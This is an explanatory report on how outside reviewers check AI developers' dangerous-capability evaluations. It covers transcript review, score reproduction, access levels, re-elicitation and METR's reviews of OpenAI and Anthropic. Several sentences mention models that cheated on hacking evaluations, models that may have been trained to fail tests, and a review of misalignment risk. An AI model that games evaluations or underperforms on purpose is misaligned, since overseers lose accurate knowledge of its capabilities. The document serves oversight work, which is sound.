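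One spurious failure in 60 is a poor estimate of the overall rate, which could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%. It is more useful for finding similar failures, because once the reviewer knows a particular tool was broken, she can search all the transcripts for the same error.

The effect of a 5% rate depends on where the spurious failures are. The invented hacking claim needed 285 failures on each of 20 simulated networks, or 5,700 in all, so a 5% rate means 285 spurious failures. If they are spread evenly, each network still has about 271 genuine failures, and the upper bound on the criminals' chance of breaking in rises only from 10% to about 10.5%. But all 285 could be on one network, perhaps because its login server never started, and the developer would then have no evidence about that network.

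The reviewer can guard against this by reading three transcripts from each network instead of 60 from the full set. The work is the same, but she is certain to read some from the broken network.

### Checking whether more compute still helps

Transcripts record when each success happened. If a developer made 200 attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens, for example, the reviewer can use the transcripts to calculate what the score would have been with a smaller budget.

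| Cap in tokens | Successes by that point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 | 6% |
| 20 million | 22 | 11% |
| 30 million | 30 | 15% |
| 40 million | 37 | 18.5% |
| 50 million | 43 | 21.5% |

The last 10 million tokens added three percentage points, so the score was still rising when the developer stopped. The reviewer should ask for a higher token cap before she accepts 21.5% as close to the model's best. If the scaffold showed the model its token budget, the model may have paced itself, and the real curve could be flatter than this one.

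When a developer claims to have ruled out a capability, the reviewer often has no successes to plot. She can instead look at partial progress, such as how many steps of a simulated attack the model had completed at each point in the run. If the model was still completing new steps when its tokens ran out, a larger budget would probably have taken it further.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

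The best-documented review of elicitation methods covers Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the team's plan, and METR published its account in October 2025.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the team had tried the method first. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

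| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted one further recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests a model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the company's earlier o3 model had not beaten human experts, so METR reasoned that a model's score on it might determine whether the model counted as High.

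METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models. METR also recommended training gpt-oss on data closer to the test. In response, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them, but the model still scored below the experts.

That made the low score more convincing, because a lack of relevant practice was now a less likely explanation. But a reviewer could still ask whether the errors o3 invented were subtle enough to teach gpt-oss much.

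METR also wanted to know how many failures were refusals. OpenAI added results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which refused almost no unsafe prompts. In response to another recommendation, OpenAI stated in the published paper what resources and skills it assumed an attacker would have.

OpenAI's response on compute was less complete. METR had asked for plots of score against compute in both biology and hacking, but it accepted a biology plot as enough. That plot shows only the effect of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. This method cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong, even if the model often gives the right one. The plot's flat curve is therefore little evidence of how the model would perform with longer attempts, or for an attacker who can check each answer.

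The review was an effective way to find omissions. It required only documents and a meeting, and it led OpenAI to train on more relevant data and to distinguish failures caused by refusal from failures caused by inability. But METR could not have predicted how much the new training would raise the score before OpenAI ran it, and nobody knows how much another round with different data would have added.

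METR also judged OpenAI's response from the published paper and the company's explanations. METR mentions no transcripts from gpt-oss in its account, so it could have missed a tool that broke during the final tests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that methodology reviews cannot catch errors that arise only when the tests run. Reading transcripts helps reviewers catch these errors, but only in the attempts they see.

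OpenAI also kept the review narrow. A recommendation was in scope only if it would improve the elicitation or add a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The time limit is sensible for a company with a release date, but attackers who have the weights face no such deadline. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors. METR treated as out of scope the case where a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result, which others could then build on.

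METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. The reference concerned OpenAI's capability thresholds, the main point on which METR remained dissatisfied.

### OpenAI's "holistic" thresholds

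METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

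A company can reasonably use judgement when classifying a model. Benchmarks have faults, as ProtocolQA did, and a company that mechanically followed one score could misclassify a model because of a bad answer key. New tests also appear between releases.

Without a threshold, the reviewer cannot tell how much a weakness in the elicitation matters. A missing scaffold that might add five points is trivial if the model is 40 points below the threshold but serious if it is three points below. She also cannot tell whether the company moved a secret threshold after seeing the scores. As a compromise, METR suggested that the developer regularly update its thresholds but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them. OpenAI has since become more open about some of its thresholds, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra gives figures for several biology tests.

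### METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. These reviews cover much more than elicitation, but they show what an expert can learn from a developer's written case.

Sometimes a developer's written argument is too weak. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

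The October review covered the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capabilities are the main reason the models are safe, the case for their safety depends heavily on how well Anthropic elicited those capabilities.

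In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had access to a private version of that report, which expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was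 defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Comparing the two versions is one of the easiest checks a reviewer can make.

METR published the review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. For the study, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

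### When the best evidence is secret

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the study. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. Evidence about a company's research methods could plausibly help them do that. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

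Readers can reasonably conclude from the public evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the claim that the pace has roughly doubled and that AI is the main cause. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

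That judgement deserves some weight, because METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free tokens and reached a less comfortable conclusion than the company's public report. METR also disclosed facts that might count against it, including that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even experts who saw everything could have reached different conclusions.

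Redaction does the most damage when readers do not know about it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's elicitation was weak, and that a reviewer would criticise 70% of weak efforts and, by mistake, 10% of good ones. If the reviewer can publish freely and makes no criticism, the chance that the effort was weak falls to about 8%. If the developer can secretly delete half of all such criticisms, a published review that contains no criticism lowers the chance only to about 15%.

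METR's agreements have differed on this point.

| Review | Developer's control over the text | What readers know about its use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Approval before publication | One passage removed, conclusions unchanged |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions, only minor changes after feedback |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

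For the last of these, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR made a similar disclosure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can place more trust in a review with that assurance than in one that does not mention redactions.

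A reviewer's statement covers only what she saw. During the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. In an elicitation review, an equivalent gap would be transcripts that the developer never handed over. The reviewer should list what she asked for and did not get.

A second reader with legal powers could reduce the public's dependence on one evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the study at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. The EU's AI Office could also demand evidence it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. Either body could tell the public whether the withheld evidence supports the reviewer's conclusion without publishing the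 secrets.

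## Reproducing the developer's results

Even someone who has read the unredacted records takes the scores largely on trust. An outside tester can check a score by rerunning the developer's own code on the same model and tasks, rebuilding the test from its written description, or writing new tasks that measure the same skill.

| Method | What she learns if the scores agree | Possible reasons if they differ |
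|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The developer's setup really does produce this score | Chance, a different model version, different machines or a false report |
| Rebuild | The description covers everything that matters to the score | A missing detail, or a mistake by either team |
| New tasks | The score reflects a general skill, not these particular tasks | Harder or easier tasks, a slightly different skill, or a model that had seen the old tasks in training |

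A failed rerun is the most worrying result because it has the fewest innocent explanations. One of them is a difference in machines, which can affect scores more than a tester might expect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running a coding benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks, and changing only the computing resources available to each task. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and some from approaches that need a lot of memory. A rerun therefore needs the developer's machine settings as well as its code.

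Failing to reproduce a developer's result is usually a reason to ask for more details before accusing anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, used a special prompt from the Chinese company Z.ai when it tested Z.ai's model on mathematics problems. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A tester who didn't know about the prompt might have concluded that Z.ai had inflated its results.

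Outside evaluators sometimes have to use new tasks. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from another Chinese developer, gives the model's score on 30 coding tasks taken from the company's internal work, and nobody outside the company can rerun that test without the tasks. If a model does much better on new tasks than on the ones the developer used to support a rule-out claim, the developer may have chosen unusually hard tasks or trained the model to fail them.

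### Comparing two scores

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40% of 100 tasks, and a tester gets 52% on 100 other tasks that test the same skill. Some of the 12-point gap could be due to chance. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.9 points for the developer and 5.0 for the tester. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points.

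The 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −2 to 26 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side. If the two setups were equally good, a gap of at least 12 points in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the developer's elicitation fell short.

The tester can get a clearer answer without writing more tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the noise into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks, because some are harder than others. The other comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If both teams use the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so most of the noise from task choice cancels out when the scores are compared. Running each task K times reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) from the model's inconsistency to 1/K of what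 it is with one attempt.

In one of Miller's examples, a third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks and the rest from the model's inconsistency. The next table applies that split to the invented scores and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a task's difficulty in one setup and its difficulty in the other.

| Tasks | Attempts per task by each team | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the 12-point gap |
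|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 7.0 points | −2 to 26 |
| Different | 10 | 4.4 points | 3 to 21 |
| Same | 1 | 6.0 points | 0.3 to 24 |
| Same | 10 | 2.6 points | 7 to 17 |

If both teams made 10 attempts at each of the same tasks, a 12-point gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. If the developer made just one attempt per task, the tester's 10 would reduce the standard error only to 4.6 points. The tester also needs the developer's result on each task, because she can't compare results task by task using the overall score alone.

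Measurements on real models show a similar improvement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that an ordinary comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple estimate. A hundred hacking tasks on five simulated networks might likewise give much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature setting, because this can change the expected score, in one of his examples from 67% to 75%.

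### Where outside scores have matched, and where they haven't

Outside evaluators seem able to reproduce developers' scores on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared published scores for eight models with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and found no statistically significant differences. The comparison could easily have missed a small exaggeration, because Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those were slightly higher than Epoch's.

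Scores for agents, which use tools over many steps, are harder to match. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. It first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek had reported 90.1% on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page, and CAISI (2026) got 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, CAISI got 74%, while SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's figure as 80.6%.

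Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 gives a more precise DeepSeek result of 73.6%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If DeepSeek made one attempt at each of about 500 tasks, a gap of seven points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), scaffold and token budget. It used a simple ReAct scaffold, which alone could account for the gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on the same benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for another model.

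Testers using the same benchmark don't always run the same tasks, either. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems for two of its models because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 80% of those 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full set. A developer's own method can also change between models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic ran the benchmark with reasoning turned off for Claude 4 and turned on for Opus 4.6.

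CAISI also gave DeepSeek V4 new tasks. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, they were only five points apart. DeepSeek may have become familiar with public tasks during training, or it may simply be worse at translating programs, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so DeepSeek's low score on PortBench was not the reason for including it.

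The largest mismatches involved OpenAI and FrontierMath, the set of expert-level mathematics problems. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, but in April 2025 Epoch got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that OpenAI's figure came from a pre-release version of the model and that the set of problems had since changed. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's suggestion that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods, so it could not say which of these mattered.

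Familiarity with the problems is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Comparing a model's score on those 50 with its score on the other 250 would help show whether familiarity had raised its overall score.

In the DeepSeek and FrontierMath cases, the developer reported the higher score, but a developer making a rule-out claim benefits from a low score. A lower score from an outside tester does little to support such a claim, because the tester may have elicited less capability than the developer did, as CAISI probably did on SWE-bench Verified. When two sound tests disagree, a regulator should judge the claim by the higher score.

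### The access a tester needs

Epoch could not explain the o3-mini gap because it knew too little about OpenAI's methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access, all of which allow at least 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most tests. The highest level allows more.

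| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, including the reasoning. She can also use a helpful-only version and turn off the filters | Brief statements about results and elicitation |
| AL2 | Grey-box: she can also fine-tune the model on her own data, change how it picks each token and see the probabilities | A detailed description of the methods |
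| AL3 | White-box: she can also examine the model's internal calculations fully and fine-tune it towards any goal she defines | Full reports and transcripts, and the design of the scaffold |

A tester with new tasks usually needs only AL1. To rebuild the developer's test, she needs the description that comes with AL2. To rerun it, she needs the scaffold's actual code, which goes beyond the information AL3 lists, but black-box access to the model may be enough. Charnock and colleagues let companies mix the levels, so a developer could hand over its code and full test reports without exposing the model's internals.

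The exact requirements depend on how the developer ran its test.

| Access | Rerun | Rebuild | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint (saved version of the model) | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Helpful-only version | If the developer used one | If the developer used one | Yes, or refusals may hide the skill |
| Internal reasoning | Useful for explaining a mismatch | Useful for explaining a mismatch | Useful for spotting refusals |
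| Fine-tuning | The developer's fine-tuned version | The right to repeat the training | Either |
| Tools and scaffold | The developer's code | A full description | Her own are enough |
| Rate limits | High enough to match the developer's attempts | The same | High enough for a precise score |
| Time | Shortest, if the code works | Longer, to build the test | Longest, to write and check the tasks |

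Rate limits, which cap how much a tester can use the model at once, may restrict how much she can learn. Suppose she plans 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, each attempt takes 10 hours, and the developer lets her run 20 at a time. The work will take 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week. In that time, she could finish about a third of her attempts. Practical problems can also narrow a test. AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, because of how it was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

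Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more than prompts and outputs. Auditors can try only some of the possible prompts, so they can't prove that a capability is absent this way. Fine-tuning may bring out dormant capabilities that no prompt reached. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, documentation and internal results. To protect the weights, they suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the model.

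Their argument is strongest when the tester is looking for hidden capabilities. It matters less for rerunning a test that used only prompts and tools, where outside-the-box access is more useful. CAISI had DeepSeek V4's weights, the deepest access possible, and still got a different coding score because it ran the test differently. The labels for access levels also vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for deeper levels, so a tester should list the exact permissions she wants in her contract.

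### What a matching score leaves open

Reproduction can show that a reported score is real, but not that it is close to the model's best. For example, if a developer and a tester both stop the model at 10 million tokens on AISI's simulated corporate network, they will both get a score of zero, even for a model that could complete the attack with more tokens.

A faithful rerun also repeats the developer's mistakes. According to Epoch AI, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three main tiers, and two teams using the same faulty answer key could easily agree on a wrong score. New tasks would avoid the faulty key, but a tester who runs them with the developer's weak scaffold will probably still get too low a score.

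A tester with four weeks should therefore spend only a few days on reruns. Rerunning a random sample of the developer's tests would probably be enough to catch widespread false reporting, and she could spend the rest of her time trying to beat the developer's scores.

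## Trying to elicit more than the developer did

In re-elicitation, an outside team tries to get a higher result from a model than its developer reported. This is the most direct check on the developer's effort, because a team that succeeds shows what the developer missed.

### When outsiders got higher scores

An early example uses InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string called a flag. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it attempted. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported a score of 81 out of 85. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

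These two figures exaggerate the effect of elicitation, because Palisade used different models from OpenAI. Its results for GPT-4o alone are a fairer guide.

| Setup for GPT-4o | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Original scaffold, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's scaffold, 30 turns | 5 | 79 |

Palisade let the model see its full history, installed software it had tried to use, made it write commands in a fixed format and had it plan before acting. When the team undid such changes one at a time, the model solved at most eight fewer puzzles, so no single change explains the gain. Some flags may have been in the training data, since an agent told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right. Even if all nine came from memory, GPT-4o solved at least 70 others.

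These scores are now out of date. In September 2026, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* used the same puzzles to test small models that people can run on their own machines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking tests, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. To test a leading model today, outsiders need harder tasks, such as attacks on whole simulated networks.

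When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it rated the model about equal to o3 at hacking puzzles and below its High threshold. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, then put GPT-5 into its own system, where a coordinator directs a team of agents with specialised tools. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the system's success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% with a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini to 79% with GPT-5.

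XBOW had swapped one model for another inside the same system, so the 24 points measure GPT-5's advantage over the older models, not how much the system added to GPT-5. The result casts some doubt on OpenAI's comparison with o3, which XBOW had found of little use, but it does not test the High threshold. De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for hacking to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

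Outsiders have also beaten developers' own setups in other fields. In late 2025 Poetiq, a small AI lab, built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45%. Poetiq's system cost $30.57 per puzzle and Deep Think cost $77.16, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified Poetiq's score on unpublished puzzles. In biology, *SpatialBench* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.1% on data analysis tasks in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 61.7% in a scaffold from the company Latch.

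The most dramatic gain of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with an open-source scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The official score came from ARC Prize, which deliberately uses a plain scaffold, so it was not Anthropic's best effort. The 25 games Strands Agents used also appear to be the public ones, while the main official results come from games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private.

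A better scaffold makes a large difference on the private games too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the other about $19,000, so better elicitation can also save money. Leading models have now nearly reached the maximum score on this benchmark.

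None of these teams set out to test a developer's rule-out claim. Their results show how much outsiders can gain through elicitation but are poor evidence of how often developers get such claims wrong.

### Designing the exercise

The outside team should start by reproducing the developer's score, because its own setup may be worse than the developer's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted old moves as the history grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score rose to 38.3%. The outside team should ask the developer which settings it recommends before trying to beat its score.

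The team needs at least the access and budget the developer had. If the claim covers attackers who can retrain the model, the team must be able to retrain it too. The token budget should suit the length of the tasks. AISI finds that in hacking and software engineering, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

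More tokens do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a joint exercise by government testers in which one model barely improved on the hacking benchmark Cybench when its token budget grew substantially. Another model usually gave up on failed tasks long before its tokens ran out. Reading a few failed transcripts first would show the team whether to spend its money on compute or on a better scaffold.

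Both sides must also count success in the same way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes running each hacking puzzle 16 times and estimating the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. An outside team that made 100 attempts might beat that score just by trying more times. To rule this out, it should give the developer's scaffold the same number of attempts and tokens as its own. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold with one whose scaffold stays fixed.

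A team that sees all the tasks in advance can build the answers into its scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into another scaffold, which is listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That scaffold scored 95.3% on the public games, a result that reflects the programmers' knowledge more than the model's ability.

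The organiser should therefore hold some tasks back. Wallace and colleagues did this when they retrained gpt-oss on hacking tasks. They trained it on 264 puzzles, used Cybench to decide when to stop, and saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test. In a re-elicitation exercise, someone other than the outside team should keep the final tasks, and the team should submit one finished setup to run on them.

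Putting human knowledge in a scaffold can be legitimate, since a skilled attacker would use his own knowledge too. It invalidates the result only if the claim is about people who lack that knowledge, such as novices.

The organiser should also set a stopping rule in advance. For example, the team could stop when it has spent its budget, or when three weeks of work on the practice tasks have produced no new successes. It should also stop if the model clearly passes the capability threshold on the held-back tasks, because the rule-out claim has then failed and further work would only make the model more dangerous.

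The team can be paid a fixed fee plus a bonus for each held-back task it unlocks. A task is unlocked if the model now succeeds at it but still fails with the developer's setup, given the same number of attempts. If bonuses were the only payment, skilled teams might avoid developers known for careful testing, leaving those developers' claims unchecked. A team paid only a fee would have little reason to embarrass a developer it hoped to work for again. A regulator or an industry fund should choose and pay the team.

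The organiser should read the transcript before paying a bonus, because a captured flag may not mean that the model solved the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations.

### Contractors, institutes and open bounties

| | Contracted team | Government institute | Open bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can be deep, under a confidentiality agreement | Often before release, sometimes deep | Usually the public interface or open weights |
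| Range of methods | One team's | Its own, plus any it buys | Wide, if enough people enter |
| Main weakness | May depend on the developer for future work | Often has little time | Uncertain turnout and little secrecy |
| Best suited to | Claims that require fine-tuning or a helpful-only version | Claims that require secret government knowledge | Hacking puzzles and other tasks that are safe to share |

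The testing of GPT-5 shows why one outside team may not be enough. Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, concluded that it fell short of being a dependable offensive security tool. XBOW was far more enthusiastic. Both could be right, because they used different systems and tasks, but someone who read only one account would have formed a different impression of the model depending on which one they read.

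A government institute can pay outsiders for methods it lacks. In 2024 AISI offered to license scaffolds that improved models' performance on tasks related to autonomy. It extended the deadline because more people were interested than it had expected.

Palisade has tried open contests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions that Palisade opened to AI agents in March 2025. The first lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its earlier agent would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and Palisade's earlier agent solved 14.

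The second competition had 62 challenges, and about two-thirds of them required the agent to connect to an outside machine. Palisade had not designed its scaffolds for that, and its three agents solved 5, 3 and 2 challenges. Another team's agent, CAI, solved 20. If Palisade had been the only tester, its best agent would have shown only a quarter of the successes that were possible at the time.

Entrants in the contests had no developer's score to beat and could bring their own agents. To test a particular claim, a bounty's organiser would have to specify the model and the budget.

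Turnout was also low. Palisade invited 14 groups to the first competition, including nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and only two accepted. None of the invited start-ups came, although another start-up and three individuals entered without an invitation. Only two teams took part in the second competition. A regulator that relied entirely on a bounty might get no serious entries and wrongly take that as evidence that the developer had elicited its model's capabilities well.

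Variety is the main advantage of a bounty, because outsiders may try things that a professional team would dismiss. ARC Prize reports that one of the winning teams in its *ARC-AGI-3* contest found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse. Petrov and Volkov present bounties as a complement to in-house work, which seems right. For an important claim, the best arrangement is probably two professional teams with different methods, plus a bounty on any tasks that are safe to publish.

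### Estimating what nobody has found

Two separate teams can also roughly estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose a developer's model failed 50 tasks. Team A unlocks 12 of them, team B unlocks 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B has therefore found half of team A's tasks. If it also found half of all the tasks that could be unlocked, its 10 must be half of the total, which is 20. In general, the estimated total N is

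N = (a × b) / m

where a and b are the numbers each team unlocked and m is the number they share. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 tasks, so about four remain undiscovered. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 25 tasks, so there could be none left or as many as nine.

The formula assumes that team B is no more likely to unlock the tasks team A unlocked than the ones it didn't. Teams that share methods violate this assumption. If both start from the same scaffold and have read the same papers, they will tend to unlock the same tasks, and the large overlap makes the estimate too low.

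| Tasks unlocked by both | Found by either team | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

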